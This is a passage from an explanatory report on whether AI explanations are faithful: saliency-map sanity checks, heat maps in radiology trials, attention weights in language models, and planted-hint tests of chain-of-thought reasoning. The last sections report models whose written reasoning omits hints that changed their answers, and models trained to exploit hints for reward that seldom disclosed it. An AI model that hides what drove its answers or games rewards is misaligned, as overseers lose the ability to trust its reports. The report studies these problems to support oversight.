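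"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. The edge detector's pictures look strikingly like those of Guided Backpropagation. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the borders of the lungs, and the result would look anatomically sensible to a doctor.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test and also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambling. This fits the view that Guided Backpropagation's problem comes from the step that makes its pictures sharp.

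### Is the test itself sound?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the choice of images could produce this result on its own. A picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a single digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one has nothing else to respond to, so their maps may match even if the method works perfectly. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which pictures the testers use.

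They therefore built tasks in which the right map had to differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each picture held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. It highlighted the correct object for each trained network, and its maps looked nothing like those of the untrained networks.

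Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned, but this is better evidence for the method than for any particular map. If a hospital randomizes the weights of its pneumonia model and the heat maps stay the same, those maps can't help a clinician distinguish the trained model from a random one, whether the cause is the method or the images. The hospital should run this test on its own model and X-rays, and treat a failure as a reason not to rely on those maps.

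*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises different problems, one of which is that noisy maps score well. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, compares small patches of two maps and is close to zero when the patches are statistically unrelated. A program that ignored the model and generated new random noise each time would therefore pass with a top score. Plain gradients are noisy, so noise may explain part of their good result.

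The other problem is that scrambling a model from the top leaves much of it unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 kinds of object still correlated with the originals, so we would expect a faithful map to change little.

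They also compared the scrambling test with an intervention, in which they replaced patches of an image with a blurred copy, in the order of importance that each map implied, and measured how the output changed. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing the order from the scrambling test. The tests in the toy models at the start contradicted each other in much the same way. Blurring tests whether the highlighted parts matter to this model, while scrambling tests whether the map would look different for another model. An edge detector could do quite well on the blurring test if models generally respond to edges.

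Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should use scrambling to rank methods or as the only reason to discard one. Their argument about untouched lower layers is much weaker once every layer is random, but their argument about noise still applies.

Researchers still use the test, but more narrowly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scrambles all the layers and reports other similarity measures, but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

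*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It tests a vision transformer, a newer kind of medical-image model. This one produces its own heat map as it runs. After full scrambling, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, where 1 means an identical pattern. But only 10.9% of the patches that had ranked in the top 10% still did, and chance alone would give about 10%. The second figure is the relevant one for a clinician, who looks at the hot spots. A vendor who reports that its maps "passed a sanity check" should have to name the measure.

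### Agreement with radiologists

Another common way to evaluate a heat map is to compare it with the area an expert marked as diseased. Cedro and Chlebus did this for 11 models and five methods, including gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. If the expert marked 700 pixels, they took the 700 pixels with the highest scores on the heat map and calculated what share fell inside the marking. For a map of random scores, this share would on average equal the share of the image that the marking covers. The table gives the range over all models and methods. Accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one.

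| Images | Accuracy (AUC) | Share expected from a random map | Share achieved by the heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 18.1% | 19.5–37.7% |
| Photographs of pets | 0.85–1.00 | 29.7% | 29.3–45.8% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% |

For pneumothorax, the models were fairly accurate, but the maps were close to random. Newer and larger models didn't help. The smallest network, with 7 million parameters, scored higher than the biggest vision transformer, with 303 million, in 11 of the 15 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny.

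Earlier studies had also found problems with the maps. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight kinds of map on chest X-rays, and each failed at least one of their criteria. Networks trained directly to mark the abnormality located it better than the maps did. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a benchmark published in 2022 by Saporta and colleagues, who compared seven methods on ten conditions, using three types of network. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located disease less well than a radiologist. Results can be much better on other tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the overlap between the highlighted area and the radiologists' marking of a tumour averaged 72% of the total area the two covered.

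Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax models may rely on cues outside the marked regions, and that tiny markings make low scores likely. Another possibility is that the models used the right regions and the maps are wrong. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure the maps' faithfulness to the models.

Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung by spotting the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A map that highlights the drain is faithful to the model but scores zero, because the drain lies outside the radiologist's marking. A map that highlights the collapsed lung gets full marks, even though it misdescribes the model. Agreement with a radiologist therefore measures whether a map is plausible to radiologists. This is the right measure for a hospital that wants software to locate disease, but the hospital should then compare the software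 with other detectors, such as the networks in Arun and colleagues' study. The score is not evidence of how the model reached its diagnosis.

### Looking for shortcuts

The drain is a shortcut, an irrelevant cue that happened to go with the right answer in the training data. The best argument for heat maps is that they can expose shortcuts, which a clinician can't see in an accuracy figure. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example from another kind of medical data. Researchers built a model to predict deaths in intensive care from many variables, and a closer look revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. If the hospital's chaplains changed their rounds, the predictions would change too.

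The same article cites DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who examined models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They used saliency maps together with generative models, which can alter an X-ray so that the classifier would judge it differently. The classifiers relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the film, and did worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers had reason to suspect this from the start, because many early datasets took their COVID-19 images and their other images from different places. The altered X-rays and the weaker results at other hospitals also confirmed what the maps suggested.

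In 2022 Adebayo and three co-authors tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut. They trained models to rely on known shortcuts and checked whether explanations would reveal them. The explanations were ineffective in that case, especially for shortcuts with no obvious location, such as a slight blur of the background.

These results are compatible because a heat map marks locations in an image, while many shortcuts are properties that a location alone doesn't identify. A highlighted patch over the ribs could mean that the model responded to a fracture, bone density, the X-ray exposure or the patient's size. Someone who already suspects the text marker can check whether the map highlights it, but someone with no suspicion has to guess what a patch means and will probably guess something medical.

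An examiner who suspects that a model relies on a marker in X-rays can also test this easily without trusting the saliency map. The examiner can cover the marker on X-rays of sick patients, or paste it onto X-rays of healthy ones, and see whether the model's score changes. The examiner can then report how much removing the marker lowered the score, and on how many images. The claim that "the model looked at the marker" needs support from that experiment. A map that shows nothing suspicious is even weaker evidence, and doesn't justify saying that the model uses no shortcuts.

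### Whether clinicians decide better

Even a faithful map is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

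Clinicians saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. They randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps. According to the University of Michigan, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

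Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians did much worse when the model's predictions were biased, and the heat maps didn't reliably offset this. With a biased model, clinicians who saw the maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. A benefit of several points is therefore still possible, but a regulator can't count on one from this trial.

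This is more worrying than a failed scrambling test because the age model's maps seem to have been roughly faithful. They highlighted bones when the question was about lungs, which is about as clear a warning as a heat map can give, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour argued that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A doctor who has never heard of shortcuts may dismiss a highlighted collarbone as a software quirk. The trial was a survey, and clinicians treating real patients may be more careful or more hurried.

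More recent research gives little reason to expect that the problem has gone away. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, and of the 33 that explicitly measured clinicians' trust, 24 reported that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model had got wrong. Two of these reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, the researchers deliberately included cases the AI had misclassified, and clinicians followed it on 86% of them. The evidence is also limited, as most of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

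Increased trust doesn't help when the model is wrong, and people readily follow wrong advice even without a map. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A heat map has to overcome an effect this large to work as a safeguard, and a map that mainly raises confidence will increase that effect.

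Even when the AI is right, the map may contribute little beyond the prediction. In one of the stronger studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. In the only study of such a system in live use, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and didn't change their diagnoses.

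Some studies report large gains. In the lung cancer study, three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they always read the plain image first, so the gain could have come from seeing the scan a second time or from being shown where to look. Neither would mean that the radiologists had learned anything about the model's reasoning. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* uses the same order with six intensive-care doctors, who recorded a diagnosis and then revised it after seeing the heat map. To test heat maps as explanations, a trial needs a group that sees the AI's prediction without the map, as Jabbour and colleagues' trial had, and cases in which the model is wrong.

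The two studies in which safety did improve had added a feature designed to stop clinicians from simply agreeing with the AI. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes agreeing take more effort, and the other asked clinicians to judge between contrasting explanations. Hospitals can also catch many biased models before any clinician sees them. The model that diagnosed pneumonia by age could have been exposed just by comparing its predictions with the confirmed diagnoses of patients over 80.

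## Attention weights shown as explanations of language models

A saliency map requires a separate calculation after the model has run, but a language model computes attention weights every time it processes a text. Software can shade each word by its weight with almost no extra computation, and the result looks like a record of which words the model relied on. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the shaded words are the ones that influenced the output.

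### Attention in official and commercial tools

The annex to the ICO's guide has an entry on "self-explaining and attention-based systems", which use a built-in tool to explain their outputs as they run. In the ICO's example, one network classifies an image, and a second network uses an "attention-directing" mechanism to turn what the first one extracted into a sentence for the user. In a separate entry on gradient methods, the ICO counts attention-based methods among the newer techniques that are making significant progress in uncovering the logic of neural networks.

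The ICO warns that self-explaining systems can mislead people or falsely reassure them, especially if they seem human. It advises developers to avoid humanlike interfaces and to display uncertainty and error. This advice is sensible, but it only covers how explanations are presented. A system with a plain interface and accurate error figures can still highlight words the model hardly used. The sentence in the ICO's example is even riskier because it comes from a second network, much like the plausible but unfaithful text that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

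Companies also sell or give away explanation tools bundled with other features. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists one from the IT company Infosys that offers explainability, fairness checks and hallucination detection through an interface for technical and non-technical users. An attention display could easily fit into such a product, and a non-technical user would probably take a darkly shaded word as a reason for the model's output.

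### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention is the step that moves information from one position in the text to another. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set out the calculation in a form that shows what a display leaves out. To update position i, the model does the following:

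1. Multiply the vectors by learned tables of numbers to get a query for position i, and a key and a value for every position j that it can draw on.
2. Score each position j by how well its key matches the query: score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d, where d is the length of the two vectors.
3. Turn the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1: α(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ over m of exp(score(i, m)). This step is called softmax.
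4. Add up what the positions carry, in proportion to the weights: y(i) = Σ over j of α(i, j) × f(x(j)). Here f(x(j)) is the value from position j after one more learned multiplication.

An attention display shows the weights, α, but not the vectors they multiply, which f produces. If a bank's model reads the words "the missed payment" in a letter, the vectors for those three words could differ greatly in size, and the display would not show the difference.

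| Word | Score | Attention weight | Size of what it carries | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.95 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| missed | 0.69 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| payment | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The display would colour "the" darkest, although it contributes least. "Missed" supplies 70% of the total in the last column, the same share that the display gives to "the". The last column is also incomplete, because it accounts for the sizes of the vectors but not their directions. If the vectors for "missed" and "payment" pointed in opposite directions, they would partly cancel.

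### Too many pictures

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, repeats this calculation many times. Its layers are stacked, and each contains several "heads" that calculate attention in parallel with their own learned numbers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads in all. If every position in a 500-token letter draws on itself and everything before it, each head produces 125,250 weights and the whole model produces about 84 million.

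Nobody can look at 84 million weights, so the software has to show one head or an average. Heads can differ greatly. *Surgery* (2026) finds that in Llama3-8B-Instruct, the first head in layer 32 concentrates its attention heavily on a single token, while the first head in layer 1 does not. An average would hide that difference, and a vendor free to choose the head could show whichever picture looks most sensible.

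Attention weights are also hard to interpret because the model has many layers. After the first layer, the position of "payment" also holds information from "missed", so a high weight on that position in layer 10 is not a high weight on the word "payment" alone. Each layer adds its result to what the position already held, so information can reach the output without receiving any attention on the way.

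### Jain and Wallace's challenge

The first large tests used simpler models with a single layer of attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then apply attention to the results. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

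Attention weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of each word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on the effect of deleting the word. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.37 with the gradient measure and about 0.3 with the deletion measure. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. The gradient and deletion measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler model that processed each word separately before applying attention, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the weak agreement, because it blends information from the whole text into every position.

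They then changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. In one negative review, the model had put high attention on the word "waste". Putting high attention on "was" instead gave practically the same output, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many other texts behaved the same way. Positive diabetes cases were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis.

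### Removing the top-weighted item

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer itself. This is an easier test than whether it identifies the important words in the original text. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in film, product and business reviews. For each text, they set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they still added up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then repeated this with a weight chosen at random.

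In models that applied attention to sentences, the top-weighted sentence mattered more than a random one. In about 8% to 12% of cases, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision while removing the random one did not, and the reverse was much rarer. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

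The "either" rule from the toy models could explain this, for example when several sentences of a question mention sport. Serrano and Smith recognised this possibility and ran a test that copes with it better. They removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed, and compared attention with other rankings. If another ranking changes the decision after fewer removals, items that mattered were too low in the attention ranking. In every model that blended information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models with no such blending, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

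### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) answered Jain and Wallace with an argument about definitions and several new experiments. They argued that attention offers an explanation but not the only possible one, so a second set of weights doesn't make the first false. Rival accounts are no objection if "explanation" means a plausible account, but Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that rivals are a fair worry if it means a faithful one.

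They also argued that the tests had been too permissive. A model calculates its attention weights with parts that were trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of those parts and had searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so it isn't surprising that its 179 weights can be changed and still give the same single output.

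In their simplest experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the models needed attention by retraining each one with equal weights on every word. They also gave the weights learned by a full model to a much simpler model that processed each word in isolation, to test whether the weights held information that another model could use. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1.

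| Task | Full model, learned attention | Full model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, borrowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 |

On the hockey and baseball posts, equal weights scored 0.934 and learned attention 0.942, so shuffling the weights was unlikely to matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped that task, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the borrowed weights nearly doubled the simple model's score, so they can't have been arbitrary.

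For a stricter version of the original test, they looked for whole models that made nearly the same predictions as the first model across a dataset, but with different attention. They found such models, but the attention generally couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had without affecting the predictions. These models' attention weights were also usually much worse guides for the simple model. On the diabetes dataset, for instance, the simple model scored 0.503 when using them.

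### What survived

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's evidence of weak correlations convincing, and the basic point that very different attention can accompany the same predictions still holds. The shuffling experiment is now much weaker evidence, at least on tasks where the model barely needs attention. Serrano and Smith's comparison of rankings is the most useful of these results for an overseer because it doesn't assume that a decision has only one explanation. It shows that attention is often a worse guide than gradients to the items a decision depended on.

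The argument about definitions is a weaker defence of attention displays than it seems. A plausible account may be enough for a researcher looking for ideas, but a bank that tells a customer which sentence of her letter led to a refusal is making a claim about the model. "An explanation, not the explanation" is a reasonable defence only if that sentence did influence the decision, which somebody still has to test. A developer can also make an attention display misleading on purpose, so a supplier's own display is poor evidence in the supplier's favour.

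*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case, and presents the model's attention over the sentences of the case as an explanation. It cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument in defence of this, but also removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks how the predictions change. The evidence for the explanation comes from this test, which would work equally well on sentences chosen without using attention.

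### Weighting by what is carried

To fix the problem in the example of "the missed payment", Kobayashi and colleagues proposed displaying the weight multiplied by the size of the vector. They tested this on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that BERT gave very high attention to the markers that separate passages, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The new measure showed that the markers contributed little, because their vectors tended to be small where their weights were large (a correlation of −0.69). Common words also generally had smaller vectors than rare ones.

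The researchers then used a German-to-English translation model to see which German word each English word drew on, and compared the answers with reference pairings. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with plain weights to 25.0% with the new measure. Two standard programs for pairing words had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The new measure is an improvement, but this comparison, like the one between heat maps and radiologists' markings, isn't an intervention test.

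The repair also covers only one attention step. It corrects for what each position carries, but not for where the position got it.

### Combining the layers

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to trace attention back to the original words. Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the paths. If the final position draws 0.8 of its content from position B, and B drew 0.5 of its content from word A one layer earlier, that path adds 0.4 to A's score. Rollout also treats half of each position's content as carried over from the layer before. Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, which is 0.5 in this example.

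"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". It measured each word's importance by replacing the word with a marker for an unknown word and recording the change in the output. In the last layer, these changes had a correlation of 0.29 with plain attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow.

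That very promising result didn't carry over well to a larger model that judged film reviews, where Abnar and Zuidema found correlations with gradients of 0.09 for plain attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They also cautioned that rollout and flow would favour the beginning of the text in models that read only from left to right, as most current chatbots do. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that they had compared their methods only with plain attention, and proposed combining attention with gradients and relevance scores instead.

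*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) compared explanation methods more broadly, on question answering with large language models. It altered parts of the input in the order each method ranked their importance and measured how the answer's wording changed. A method scores higher the better it separates the parts that matter from the parts that don't.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | −0.006 |
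| Attention rollout | 0.082 |
| New method combining attention across layers (MACS) | 0.315 |
| Relevance traced back through the whole network (AttnLRP) | 0.323 |

Rollout was barely better than chance, but the new method did about as well as one that uses much more of the model's calculation. Attention across layers therefore contains usable information about which inputs matter. A supplier who says that its display "combines all the layers" hasn't specified the method, because that description fits both the second and third rows of the table.

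Another option is to change the model. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained recurrent networks so that their representations at different positions were less alike. Removing items in order of attention, highest first, then changed the decision much sooner. Ordinary attention already did well on question answering, because removing the words that contain the answer leaves the model with nothing to find. The explanations apply only to the retrained model, so the organisation would have to deploy that model to use them.

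*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several more repairs. It also mentions that two researchers asked in 2020 why people who want to know which inputs mattered should try to fix attention when methods designed for that purpose already exist. It's a good question, although those methods have problems of their own, as the pneumothorax maps showed. The strongest reason to keep working on attention is that the weights are part of the model's real calculation. This makes them useful to someone tracing that calculation, but it doesn't mean that a heat map of them explains why the model acted as it did.

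### Attention sinks

In large language models, plain attention displays often show most of the colour on the first token, which is usually just a marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of such "attention sinks", tokens that draw a lot of attention while carrying little information. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest attention in 98% of heads. Image models also have sinks, typically on patches of plain background.

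A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant at some point in the text can't give every position a low weight, so the surplus goes to a token where it has little effect. *SinkRouter* (2026) supports this by measuring the vector that the start marker carries. Its size stays close to zero across the layers, as with "the" in the example, so even a very high weight adds almost nothing. The attention doesn't depend on meaning either, since *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks persist even in strings of random tokens.

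To a specialist, a sink suggests that the head is contributing little at that point. To everyone else it is clutter, but hiding it makes the display misleading. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.95 to the start marker, 0.03 to "missed" and 0.02 to "payment". If the software hides the marker and rescales the rest, "missed" gets 60% and "payment" 40%. The display then shows strong attention to two meaningful words, although the head was close to idle. Anyone who relies on such a display needs to know whether it leaves out any tokens and whether it rescales the others.

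Su and colleagues describe newer designs that reduce sinks, including gated attention, which lets the model directly reduce a head's contribution. Attention displays from these models should look cleaner, but the weights would still not show what information each position carries. The cleaner displays may well convince readers more than they should.

Removing the sinks also wouldn't guarantee that attention reveals why a model behaved as it did. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. In the situations that produced most of the failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. An overseer couldn't have told a failure from a success using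 these averages. A few heads may still have behaved differently, since the figures average over all of them.

### Where information could have come from

Attention weights support some claims about a model. In a transformer, information passes between positions only through attention, so the weights show which positions a given head could draw on at a given layer, and in what proportions. A model that reads from left to right gives every later position a weight of exactly zero, so a sentence at the end of a letter can't have affected how the model processed the opening. A low but nonzero weight rules out much less, because the same information may have arrived through another head or an earlier layer.

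Attention can also suggest what to test. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, their model got the number of a verb wrong. Rollout and flow both gave high scores to a plural noun that wasn't the verb's subject, which suggested that the model had matched the verb to the wrong noun. Making that noun singular reversed the model's answer. That reversal is the evidence that the noun caused the error, but without the scores the researchers would have had to guess which word to change first.

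## Whether a model's written reasoning names what moved its answer

Readers have to guess at the reason behind a heat map or a shaded word, but a language model's chain of thought gives a reason in plain language. That text can still omit what determined the answer, and researchers usually test for this by planting hints in the prompt.

### The planted-hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a standard version of the experiment:

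1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask the question again with a hint pointing to that option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer has switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

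acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions and the model gives the hinted answer to 160 of them in the second round. It had already given that answer to 40 of these in the first round, so it switched on 120. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 of those 120, the rate is 25%. The other 380 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected those answers.

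Some switches may be accidental, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If 12 of the 120 switches would have happened without a hint, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the fairer figure is 30 out of 108, or 28%. Young reduced this problem by setting the models to always pick their most likely next word.

### Early experiments

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The written reasoning never included the ordering, and when the models picked a wrong option, it contained a detailed justification for that option.

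Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. In that problem, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model calculated that 6% of the population own at least four, instead of the correct 7.2%. Because 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.

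On other tasks it hardly did. In the table, a score of 0 means the edit never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the edit changed it more often.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
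| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The science result is easy to understand, because a model that gets 96% right without reasoning has little need for it. The logic result is odder, because the reasoning often changed the model's answers but hardly made them more accurate. Whether reasoning improves accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a model uses it.

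Lanham and colleagues also found evidence against two ways that written reasoning might improve a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit probably didn't come from information encoded in the choice of words. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did.

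Even when an edit does change the answer, the answer may have had other causes that the text omits.

### Reasoning models and further training

Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of them with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young notes that the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space alone doesn't explain the omissions.

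Chen and colleagues also found that further training that rewarded models for correct results made them acknowledge hints somewhat more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for a higher reward, they exploited them increasingly often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a model no incentive to disclose how it reached that answer.

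DeepSeek-R1 has since received very different scores. Chua and Evans, whose results Barez and colleagues cite, found that it mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the reasoning training. Young measured 74.8%, and also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Because the rate depends heavily on the experiment, an overseer can learn very little from one that a developer quotes without the wording of the hints.

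### Twelve more recent models

Young tested 12 reasoning models, including flagship releases from late 2025 and early 2026, on 498 questions. Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switched answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Two models of the same size, 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

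These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues' figures, but that doesn't prove that models have become more open about what influenced their answers. Young's hints were more explicit, which may make them easier to notice and mention, and the judge may have accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. All 12 models also have publicly available weights, so the results don't show how closed commercial models would perform.

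A model with a good acknowledgement rate can still be easy to sway. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but it also switched to the hinted answer about twice as often (44.6% of hinted runs against 22.4%). An overseer who wants to know how often hidden influences change answers needs to multiply each model's switching rate by its share of cases where it didn't acknowledge the hint, which gives roughly 14% for both.

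### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young used two methods to decide whether each text acknowledged the hint. In the main one, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. The second method searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three language models.

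| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
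| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

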